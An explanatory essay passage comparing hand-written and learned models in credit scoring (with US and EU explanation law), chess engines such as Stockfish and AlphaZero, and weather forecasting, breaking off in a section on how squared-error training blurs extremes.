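
| Feature | Lowest points | Middle points | Highest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | Under 1 year: 120 | 1 to 5 years: 135 | Over 5 years: 155 |
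| Bank accounts | None: 115 | Current only: 140 | Current and savings: 155 |
| Missed payments in 2 years | Two or more: 95 | One: 125 | None: 165 |
| Credit applications in 6 months | Three or more: 130 | One or two: 145 | None: 155 |

An applicant with the middle answer in every row scores 545. On the card, that score means odds of repayment of about 4.5 to 1, and the lender refuses the loan. Compared with the best possible answers, the applicant lost 40 points for the missed payment, 20 for time in the job, 15 for bank accounts and 10 for applying for credit elsewhere. The lender can read the main reasons for the refusal from these losses.

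### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 limits the features a lender may use. A lender can't act on Durand's finding about women, for example, because the Act prohibits sex discrimination. The Act and its regulation also entitle people who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it.

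CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a main reason, even if the applicant would find it hard to see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, so an applicant can receive a lawful explanation and still not know what would have been long enough.

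The commentary describes two ways to choose the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. Neither method compares the applicant with the best possible answers. The averages below are invented.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Points below it | Average of all applicants | Points below it |
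|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 135 | 150 | 15 | 146 | 11 |
| Bank accounts | 140 | 144 | 4 | 153 | 13 |
| Missed payments | 125 | 156 | 31 | 160 | 35 |
| Credit applications | 145 | 150 | 5 | 152 | 7 |

Missed payments are the first reason whichever comparison the lender uses. The second is time in the job if the lender compares the applicant with people near the pass mark, and bank accounts if it compares the applicant with everyone. Both lists are correct, and the regulation allows either. So even with the most readable kind of model, the reasons depend partly on a choice of comparison that the applicant never sees.

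### When a learned model replaces the card

Each tree in the additive pneumonia model used only one variable. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, one tree can use several features, so the effect of one feature depends on the applicant's values for the others. A neural network also mixes its inputs. The table shows the scores such a model might give for two features.

| | Low card balance | High card balance |
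|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 640 | 630 |
| Missed payment | 600 | 540 |

A high balance lowers the score by 10 points for someone who has never missed a payment and by 60 for someone who has. Because the effect isn't fixed, the lender can't read the reasons for a score directly from the model and needs a post hoc explanation.

Lenders often use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members. The method starts with a baseline applicant, changes one feature at a time to the real applicant's value, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the features, then averages the score changes for each feature.

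Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who scores 540 and has a missed payment and a high balance. The first baseline is a typical applicant with neither problem, who scores 640.

| Order of changes | Effect of missed payment | Effect of high balance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | −40 | −60 |
| High balance first | −90 | −10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −65 | −35 |

The two Shapley values add up to −100, the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. The missed payment is the main reason for the refusal.

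The baseline could instead be someone who only just passed. With a pass mark of 600, that is a person with a missed payment and a low balance. The real applicant has also missed a payment, so this feature is the same for both and its Shapley value is zero. The balance accounts for all of the remaining 60 points and is the only reason. Both baselines are reasonable, and they resemble the two comparisons in the American commentary. Programs usually average over a sample of people rather than use a single baseline, but someone still has to choose the sample.

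On a scorecard, the order of changes makes no difference, so each Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the baseline's. The calculation therefore extends the older method to models in which features interact, and it has the same problem of choosing a baseline. It also adds a new problem, because the value of −35 for the balance is an average of −60 and −10 and doesn't show how lowering the balance would change the score. Paying it down would raise the score by 60 points, enough to pass.

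The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so 20 features produce more than a million. Programs use shortcuts, some of which give exact results for tree models. A harder problem is that some combinations describe people who don't exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The model has no data on such people, so its scores for them depend largely on its inductive bias. These scores can still affect the reasons given to a real applicant.

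### American guidance on complex models

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders who use models of this kind still owed applicants specific reasons, even if the model made those reasons hard to identify. It warned in a footnote that post hoc explanations are approximations, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In further guidance, CFPB (2023) added that lenders could not simply tick the nearest item on the government's sample form if doing so misinformed the applicant.

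The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025), and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that they were among 67 documents withdrawn that day and explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

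Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever model they use, because the withdrawal did not repeal the Act or the regulation. But they have less guidance on how to do it. Both methods in the commentary assume that an applicant has a separate score for each factor. The commentary also accepts other methods that give substantially similar results, but this test is hard to apply to a boosted-tree model, which has no separate scores to compare.

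### The right to an explanation in Europe

In the European Union, the duty to give reasons comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to far more than credit. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Before the ruling, a credit agency could argue that it only calculated the score and left the decision to the lender. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises the case, C-634/21, which concerned the German agency SCHUFA.

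In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU then considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the information it sent her implied that her credit standing was very good, which didn't fit the refusal.

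An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of answers that earned the same value. This amounts to giving her the scorecard and her points on it. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

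The Court of Justice focused on whether she could understand the explanation. It held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually used to reach her result, however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

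A model can therefore be transparent in Lipton's sense, because a person can work through it, and still not satisfy the law. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the two-feature example, the lender could say that the applicant would have scored 600 with a lower balance, or 630 without the missed payment, and that either score would have passed. These statements need no baseline and are exactly true of the model. With dozens of features, though, the lender would have to choose which of many changes to mention.

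The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone is refused credit. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using such a system. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

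The Act's definition of AI leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would exclude a scorecard whose points a lender chose by hand. It clearly covers a boosted-tree model. A scorecard built with logistic regression is harder to classify, because people chose the form of the equation and the regression calculated the points. The GDPR makes no such distinction, so an automated refusal can require an explanation whichever model produced it.

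### How much accuracy is at stake

Hoadley's scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network in 2001, but learned models have done slightly better in most later comparisons. Stefan Lessmann and colleagues tested 41 methods on eight credit datasets in *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (2015). Several methods, including random forests, predicted significantly better than logistic regression.

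Andreas Fuster and colleagues predicted defaults on millions of American mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2022). The AUC was about 0.85 for logistic regression and 0.86 for a random forest, a gap that can be worth a lot of money to a large lender. But a logistic regression that divided the main measurements into ranges, as a scorecard does, closed part of that gap.

Additive models may close most of the remaining accuracy gap. In 2018 FICO, the company Fair and Isaac founded, invited researchers to explain black-box models of home loan repayment. Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues instead submitted an additive model, which they reported was as accurate as neural networks. Their result fits Rudin's argument about readable models, but it comes from her own group and a single data set.

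Lenders can also constrain a boosted-tree model so that, for example, an extra missed payment never raises the score. This rules out patterns like the asthma finding for any feature whose correct direction people know. The reasons for a refusal can still depend on the baseline, however. In the two-feature example, each problem always lowers the score, so the scores already obey such a constraint, yet the two baselines lead to different reasons.

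A simpler remedy is to use separate scorecards for different groups of applicants. One card, for people who have missed a payment, could take off 60 points for a high balance, and another, for those who haven't, could take off 10. Together the cards would reproduce all four scores in the example exactly. But everyone on the first card has missed a payment, so comparing applicants within that card would never identify the missed payment as a reason for refusal. To give accurate reasons, the lender would also have to count the points an applicant lost by being placed on that card.

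## Chess: from written rules of evaluation to a trained network

For about seventy years, most chess programs scored a position much as a lender scores an applicant. People listed the things that make a position good and gave each one a weight, and the program added up the points. Unlike lenders, chess programmers have no legal duty to explain a score, and they can test a new model by having it play the old one tens of thousands of times. In Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, a trained network has replaced the written list.

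### Search and evaluation

A computer could in principle play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game, but Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed that this is impossible in practice. A typical position allows about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 possibilities, and a 40-move game has about 10¹²⁰ possible lines. A machine that calculated a million of these lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

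A chess program, or engine, therefore looks only some moves ahead and estimates which side is better off in the positions it reaches. Looking ahead is called search, and estimating is called evaluation. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which gives nine positions to evaluate. A higher score is better for White, so Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. This makes White's three moves worth +1, −7 and −6, and White should play the first. This procedure is called minimax.

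Many engines, including Stockfish, save time with a refinement called alpha-beta search. Suppose the engine has found that the first of White's possible moves is worth +1, and then finds a Black reply to the second that scores −7. It can ignore Black's other replies to the second move, because White already has a better move. If the engine happens to look at Black's best reply first each time, it evaluates five positions instead of nine and still chooses the same move.

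### Shannon's formula

Shannon proposed this evaluation:

f = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM.

Δ is White's count minus Black's, so ΔQ is 1 if White has one more queen than Black. K, Q, R, B, N and P are kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on the same file), backward (left behind by its neighbours) and isolated (with no friendly pawn on either side). M is mobility, the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 makes losing it worse than losing all the other pieces combined.

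Suppose White is a knight ahead, has one more doubled pawn than Black and has five more legal moves.

| Term | White's count minus Black's | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Doubled pawns | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Legal moves | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3 |

The extra mobility exactly makes up for the weak pawn, so White is ahead by the value of the knight. A chess player can follow every step of this calculation and may well disagree with one. Shannon took the piece values from ordinary chess teaching, but he called the 0.5 and 0.1 his "rough estimate" and wrote that the formula needed many more terms. He also thought every principle of chess probably had a counterexample.

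The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead for a single move. Shannon proposed keeping the formula and searching until the captures were over.

*Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, a 1950 symposium paper that responded to Shannon, pointed out the more general difficulty that skilled players use subtle and complex concepts, which a programmer has to reduce to their simplest form. Mobility, for example, becomes a count of legal moves, which gives a useless move as much credit as a strong one.

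### Samuel's checkers program

Shannon chose both the terms and the weights, whereas Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, let the program set the weights. He preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. He supplied 38 terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time and kept the rest in reserve.

The program learned by saving its evaluation of each position and, on its next turn, comparing it with the score it got by searching ahead. The search score was usually more reliable because it took later moves into account. If the score rose from 2 to 5, for example, the first evaluation was probably too low, and the terms that had counted in the program's favour needed more weight.

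For each term, the program kept a running correlation between the sign of the term and the sign of these corrections. The term with the highest correlation received the largest weight, and the other weights were smaller by powers of two, so a term with a third of the highest correlation received an eighth of the largest weight. When a term repeatedly had the lowest correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the term at the top.

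To practise, the program played against itself under the names Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its formula during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's formula. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign. Each weight was legible, but anyone reading them halfway through would have learned little about checkers. Samuel then made several changes, such as introducing new terms less often, and the weights became much more stable.

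Some fairly good amateurs who played the program in games 15 to 21 of those first 28 found it tricky but beatable. Samuel wrote that by the 28th game its play was approaching a "better-than-average" standard. He concluded that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

Samuel fixed one further term by hand, the program's advantage in pieces. If that term's sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. The program learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones, so without the fixed term it could have reached perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, whose number never changes.

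He also wanted the program to invent its own terms, but knew of no satisfactory way to do it. He had tried and failed to define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use, so those concepts were not on the list. He mentioned neural networks as an alternative, but thought they were far from practical use.

### Stockfish replaces its written evaluation

Stockfish is a free chess engine developed by volunteers. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with a formula like Shannon's but much longer. The formula had terms for many features, including material, mobility, king safety, threats and space, and many of the terms were built from smaller rules. Experts wrote the terms, and the developers tuned them using Fishtest, a system that plays large numbers of games between versions of the engine.

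On 6 August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that could also evaluate positions. According to their announcement, the design of this "efficiently updatable neural network", or NNUE, came from engines for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network's inputs describe only which pieces stand on which squares. Nobody writes in terms for king safety or weak pawns, so the network has to learn any further features in training.

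In a simplified version, each input is 1 if a particular kind of piece is on a particular square, and 0 otherwise. Each unit in the first layer adds up its weights for all the inputs that are 1. When a knight moves to an empty square, only two inputs change, so the program can subtract the weights for the old square and add those for the new one. With 30 pieces on the board and 1,000 units, a fresh calculation would take about 30,000 additions and subtractions, but the update takes only 2,000. In Stockfish's network, each input also depends on the position of a king, so a king move requires more recalculation. The later layers are small enough to compute again each time. Speed matters because an engine may evaluate millions of positions before it makes one move, and a better evaluation is of little use if it slows the search too much.

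The developers trained the network on millions of positions that an engine had scored by searching to a moderate depth. The network learned to estimate, without searching, the score that a search would give. Samuel's program had corrected its weights in a similar way. A search also needs a way to evaluate positions, and Stockfish had used the written rules until then, so some of the experts' knowledge probably reached the network through these scores.

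The developers then played the engine with the network against the engine with the written evaluation.

| Conditions | Games | Network won | Network lost | Drawn | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor thread, 10 seconds plus 0.1 per move | 60,000 | 24,193 | 8,543 | 27,264 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |
| Eight threads, 20 seconds plus 0.2 per move | 40,000 | 12,756 | 2,677 | 24,567 | 89.5 ± 2.0 |

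On Elo, the usual rating scale in chess, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the available points, with a draw counting as half, so a player with a 93-point lead should score about 63 per cent. The gain depends somewhat on the hardware, and a match between two versions of one engine may not predict results against other opponents. Still, few comparisons between a human-authored and a machine-learned model are this clear, and the pneumonia researchers had far too few patients to make one.

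For the next few years the developers left the written evaluation in the program unchanged. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation for deleting it. They had hoped its ideas would provide new inputs for the network or improve the search, but this "did not materialize". The written evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, and the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a fast, rough answer was enough. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the engine's rating by about 2 Elo, or roughly three game points per thousand games.

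According to its release notes, Stockfish 16.1 removed the written evaluation in 2024. Some sources date the removal to July 2023, when the developers deleted it from the development version. Version 16.1 also introduced a second network to evaluate easily decided positions quickly, which had been the written formula's last task.

People still write much of a chess engine, though the computer scientist Richard Sutton has drawn a general conclusion about hand-built knowledge from cases like chess. In Stockfish, people wrote the code for the rules of the game, the alpha-beta search and the procedure for training the network. The trained network replaced only the hand-written code that estimates how good a position is.

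### Users who missed the written terms

In *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, Soszynski (2023) asked a chess-programming forum what had happened to the setting that switched the network off. A user called amchess replied that removing the old evaluation was a very bad idea. He said he could match its main terms, about a dozen, to the principles in strategy books, while the network was a black box. He wanted to switch terms off to imitate weaker players. He also compared the two evaluations of a position to see where the network departed from textbook chess, and wrote that many grandmasters found this useful.

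Another user, syzygy, answered that he had never heard anyone describe the written evaluation as human-like. To him it had always produced "typical computer play". He added that if the network played better by breaking old principles, students could rewrite the textbooks, and anyone who preferred the old version could still download it.

They were partly talking about different things. The written evaluation was decomposable in Lipton's sense, because each term meant something to a chess player. But the engine chose its moves by applying that evaluation to so many positions that no person could follow the whole calculation. With the king-safety term switched off, it would still examine far more positions than a person could, so it would not necessarily play like a beginner, who neglects the king but also sees only a few moves ahead. In the same thread, Althoff suggested instead training a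 network on games by players of the right strength.

### Textbook concepts inside AlphaZero

Losing the written terms would matter less if people could find something like them inside a network. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for them in DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random weights. Its network estimates the result of the game and gives each possible move a probability, and a search uses both to choose a move. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games. Its training used no human games or written evaluation, so AlphaZero could not have copied textbook concepts from either.

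The researchers needed concepts that a computer could calculate, and they took many from the written evaluation in Stockfish 8. They added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes to recover each concept from the network's activations, and trained each probe on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during the network's million training steps.

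Many concepts began to get easier for the probes to recover at around 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, the probes could recover Stockfish 8's total score from the tenth layer onwards with an R² above 0.75. Probes trained on the later layers could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network seems to look at least one move ahead before any search begins. The probes recovered many concepts better from the activations than from the network's raw input, which suggests that the network had partly calculated them.

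McGrath and colleagues also fitted a formula much like the first part of Shannon's to AlphaZero's evaluations. It multiplied the difference in the number of each kind of piece by a weight, added the results, and passed the total through a curve that kept it between −1 and 1. From about 128,000 training steps, the fitted weights were close to the values in chess books, which shows that self-play led to roughly the values that human players had settled on. The network may not add up pieces in this way, though, because the formula was fitted to its output afterwards.

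When the researchers used broader concepts instead of piece counts, material became important first, at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the paper, came to a similar conclusion before seeing the other results, by watching games between versions of the network from different stages of training. He reported that the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it evaluated material better, and that the next improvement was mainly in king safety.

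Some of the probes' largest errors came in twelve positions where White could capture Black's queen. In each, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was far too favourable to White. The formula in Stockfish could ignore such a capture because the program's search would continue until the exchange was over, as Shannon had recommended. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to allow for the capture. What an evaluation needs to include therefore depends on the search used with it.

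As with any linear probe, success doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the concepts. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with a concept, and that there is no R² threshold above which a concept counts as present. Failures are just as hard to interpret. Many of the concepts the probes couldn't recover involved pawns, but this may be because the probes were designed to rely on few activations and information about pawns is spread over many.

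The network's preferences also varied from one training run to another. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black's main replies are to bring out a knight or advance a pawn on the edge of the board. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. Two of the networks gave the knight move a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave the pawn move a probability nearly as high. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so this looks like another case of Breiman's Rashomon effect. Someone who had only one of the networks could easily have mistaken its preference for a fact about chess.

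### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The probes had tested only for concepts that people already knew. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that chess players did not yet know, and then to teach them to grandmasters.

They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. For each position they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a set of weights, v, that gave the network's activations a higher total along the chosen line:

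v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step.

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the chosen line and z⁻ for those in a rejected one. Many sets of weights can satisfy this condition, so the researchers took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. They treated the result as a candidate concept, a possible reason for preferring one plan to another.

The researchers first checked the method on strategic themes that people had already labelled. When they pushed the network's activations slightly in the direction of a theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the direction affects the network's choice of move.

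To test whether each new candidate concept could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of the network on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose AlphaZero's move in other positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then checked for novelty by comparing activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with activations from as many positions in human games. They kept a concept only if the activation patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than those from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts.

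Four grandmasters took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each attempted puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages below are the researchers' own and are based on 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth.

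| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. But the fourth player's gain was a single puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players. The grandmasters may also have learned what AlphaZero's moves look like in general, rather than any particular concept. The researchers had separated these two kinds of learning in the student networks by training some of them on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters.

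The players' comments show more clearly what they learned. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move left a weakness that in one line let White give up the queen for lesser pieces. The grandmaster called the idea clever. Provoking a pawn like this is familiar in human chess, so the new part was mainly the plan that followed. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

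Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the lesson, but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players give more priority to principles such as king safety, and that this concept might need more examples.

The researchers had only lists of weights and sets of example positions, so they gave the grandmasters no definitions of the concepts. To describe the concepts in words, they calculated which human-labelled concepts each one was most closely related to. The concept with the bishop was related to space and recapturing pieces. Both labels fit the puzzles, but neither is precise enough for a programmer to add the concept to a formula like Shannon's.

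## Weather: physical equations and forecasts learned from past weather

A weather model has to estimate the next state of the atmosphere, whereas a chess program can calculate the position after each move exactly and has to estimate only how good it is. For more than seventy years, computers have forecast the weather by solving the equations of physics in small steps. Neural networks trained on past weather now predict many aspects of it more accurately and with far less computation, and the large forecasting centres run both kinds of model.

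### From Bjerknes to the first computer forecasts

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed treating weather forecasting as a physics problem. A forecaster would need an accurate description of the atmosphere at one moment and the laws governing how each state develops from the one before. Bjerknes counted seven quantities to predict at every point: pressure, temperature, density, humidity and the wind in three directions. He had seven equations for them, drawn from Newton's laws of motion, the conservation of mass, the behaviour of gases and the laws of heat. Like Gauss, he took the form of his model from physics, but nobody could solve these equations exactly.

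The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson replaced the differential equations that describe the atmosphere with arithmetic on a grid, a method he published in *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process* (1922). While serving with an ambulance unit in France during the First World War, he calculated by hand how the pressure over central Europe should have changed in six hours on 20 May 1910. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, more than the usual difference between a deep storm and a strong high, but barometers had hardly moved that day.

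The error came mainly from Richardson's starting data. Pressure at the ground is the weight of the air above, so it rises when more air flows into a column than out of it. If wind enters one side of a cell 200 km wide at 10 metres per second and leaves the other side at 9, at every height, the air in the cell increases by about 11 per cent in six hours, and the pressure rises by more than 100 hPa. In the real atmosphere inflow and outflow almost cancel, but errors in Richardson's wind data kept them from cancelling in his calculation. Peter Lynch repeated the calculation for *The Emergence of Numerical Weather Prediction* (2006), first smoothing the data so that winds and pressures were in balance, and got a change of less than 1 hPa.

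Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann made the first computer forecasts in 1950. They avoided Richardson's problem by using a single equation for how the air's rotation changes at one height. This equation leaves out the fast pressure waves that unbalanced data produce. Their grid had 270 points about 736 km apart, and the ENIAC computer needed about 24 hours to produce a 24-hour forecast.

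### One step on the grid

Today's physical models solve equations much closer to Bjerknes's full set. The best known is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which about 35 countries support. Its grid has more than 800 million cells, each about 9 km wide, stacked in 137 layers.

To see what happens in each cell, take a row of cells 10 km wide with a west wind of 10 metres per second. One cell is at 15°C and its western neighbour is at 14°C. The wind carries the cooler air in, and a simple rule for the new temperature is

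new T = T − u × Δt × (T − T_west)/Δx,

where u is the wind speed, Δt the length of the step and Δx the width of a cell. With a step of 300 seconds, the temperature falls by 10 × 300 × 1/10,000, or 0.3 degrees, to 14.7°C. The program makes similar calculations for the other quantities. If pressure falls by 1 hPa over 100 km, for example, the air accelerates towards the low pressure and gains about 0.25 metres per second in the same five minutes, while the Earth's rotation turns it sideways. The program then starts again from the new values.

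The step can't be too long. With a step of 3,000 seconds instead of 300, the rule gives 12°C, colder than either cell, and further steps would soon produce nonsense. The European Centre's model avoids this limit by tracing each cell's air back to where it was when the step began.

### Formulas for what the grid misses

Many clouds are much smaller than a 9 km cell, so the grid can't represent them directly. Modellers write approximate formulas, called parameterizations, that estimate the combined effect of such processes from the cell's average conditions. Hilding Sundqvist and colleagues used this one for the share of a cell that cloud covers:

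C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀)).

H is the cell's average relative humidity, and H₀ is the humidity at which the first clouds appear. When H is 95 per cent, cloud covers half the cell if H₀ is 80 per cent, and 59 per cent of it if H₀ is 70 per cent. No law of physics gives the value of H₀, so modellers adjust it until the clouds or the sunlight in the model match observations.

A large model contains many such choices. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) lists some that the European Centre changed in November 2024, including a new rule that water in certain clouds stays liquid above −20°C. Modellers also increasingly use calculation to set the numbers in their formulas. The German weather service leads in forecasts of air temperature for the first few days, mostly because its system keeps retuning its parameters, according to *Medium-range forecast skill of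 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026). The European Centre plans to tune a parameter that controls how easily tall vegetation releases water. People still chose the form of the formula that contains this parameter, so the model remains human-authored in the sense used here.

### A network in place of the equations

A learned model replaces the whole calculation with a neural network. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the general form as

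x(t + Δt) = N(x(t)),

where x is the state of the global atmosphere, N is the network and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. Feeding the output back in as the next input gives a longer forecast.

Pangu-Weather, which the Chinese company Huawei released in 2022, was one of the first such networks to rival the best physical model. It is a transformer that describes the atmosphere by wind, temperature, humidity and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus four quantities at the surface. That comes to about 72 million numbers on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart. Huawei trained it on weather from 1979 to 2017 to predict the state 24 hours later with the smallest average absolute error.

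Huawei's team trained four networks, with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. For a 32-hour forecast, a user runs the 24-hour network once, the 6-hour network once and the 1-hour network twice, because fewer steps leave fewer chances for errors to build up. Each network took about 16 days to train on 192 graphics processors, but once trained it makes a one-day forecast in under two seconds on one processor. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the American weather agency's learned model, excluding training, uses 0.3 per cent of the computing of its physical counterpart for a 16-day forecast.

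### How the forecasts compare

The European Centre has run a learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physical model, the IFS, since February 2025. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than the IFS's for most quantities. Haiden and colleagues found that its upper-air forecasts stay useful roughly eight hours longer. The lead tends to shrink as the IFS improves, unless the developers retrain the network on newer data. By 2025 the IFS had slightly overtaken Pangu-Weather.

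The learned systems have been particularly good at predicting where hurricanes will go. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison over 13 Atlantic storms by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. The Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts were off by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main American physical model. The comparison left out the European Centre's model, usually the stronger of the two physical models. But the next year, the DeepMind model had the smallest track errors of any publicly available guidance up to September (Lowry 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

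Physical models are still better in several situations. Haiden found that AIFS forecasts of air temperature are worse in mountainous areas, and the AIFS grid is more than three times as coarse as the IFS grid. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* calls the physical model indispensable for fine detail and for processes linking the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. Learned models also tend to make storms too weak. Hodges, Hunt and Volonté tracked more than 1,000 storms outside the tropics in seven learned models. The tracks were about as accurate as those of the IFS for ten days, but the storms were not deep enough.

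The bias is larger in tropical cyclones. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AIFS underestimated the strongest winds of the 2025 storms by almost 29 knots on average. They trained a second, smaller model on its past errors, which cut the bias to about 2 knots. DeepMind included a database of historical cyclones in the training data for its WeatherNext Cyclones system. That system beat leading operational models on track and intensity by a day or more of lead time, according to the abstract that Human Progress reproduces in *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*. Forecasts of overly weak storms therefore seem to result from the coarse grid and training of the earlier networks, and a learned model can largely avoid them.

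### Record heat and squared errors

Training a network to minimise squared error is part of the reason its forecasts blur sharp features and weaken extremes several days ahead, when many outcomes are possible. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40°C, depending on when a front arrives. A forecast of 35 has an average squared error of 25, while a forecast of either 30 or 40 averages 50. The network therefore learns to predict 35, a temperature that won't occur.

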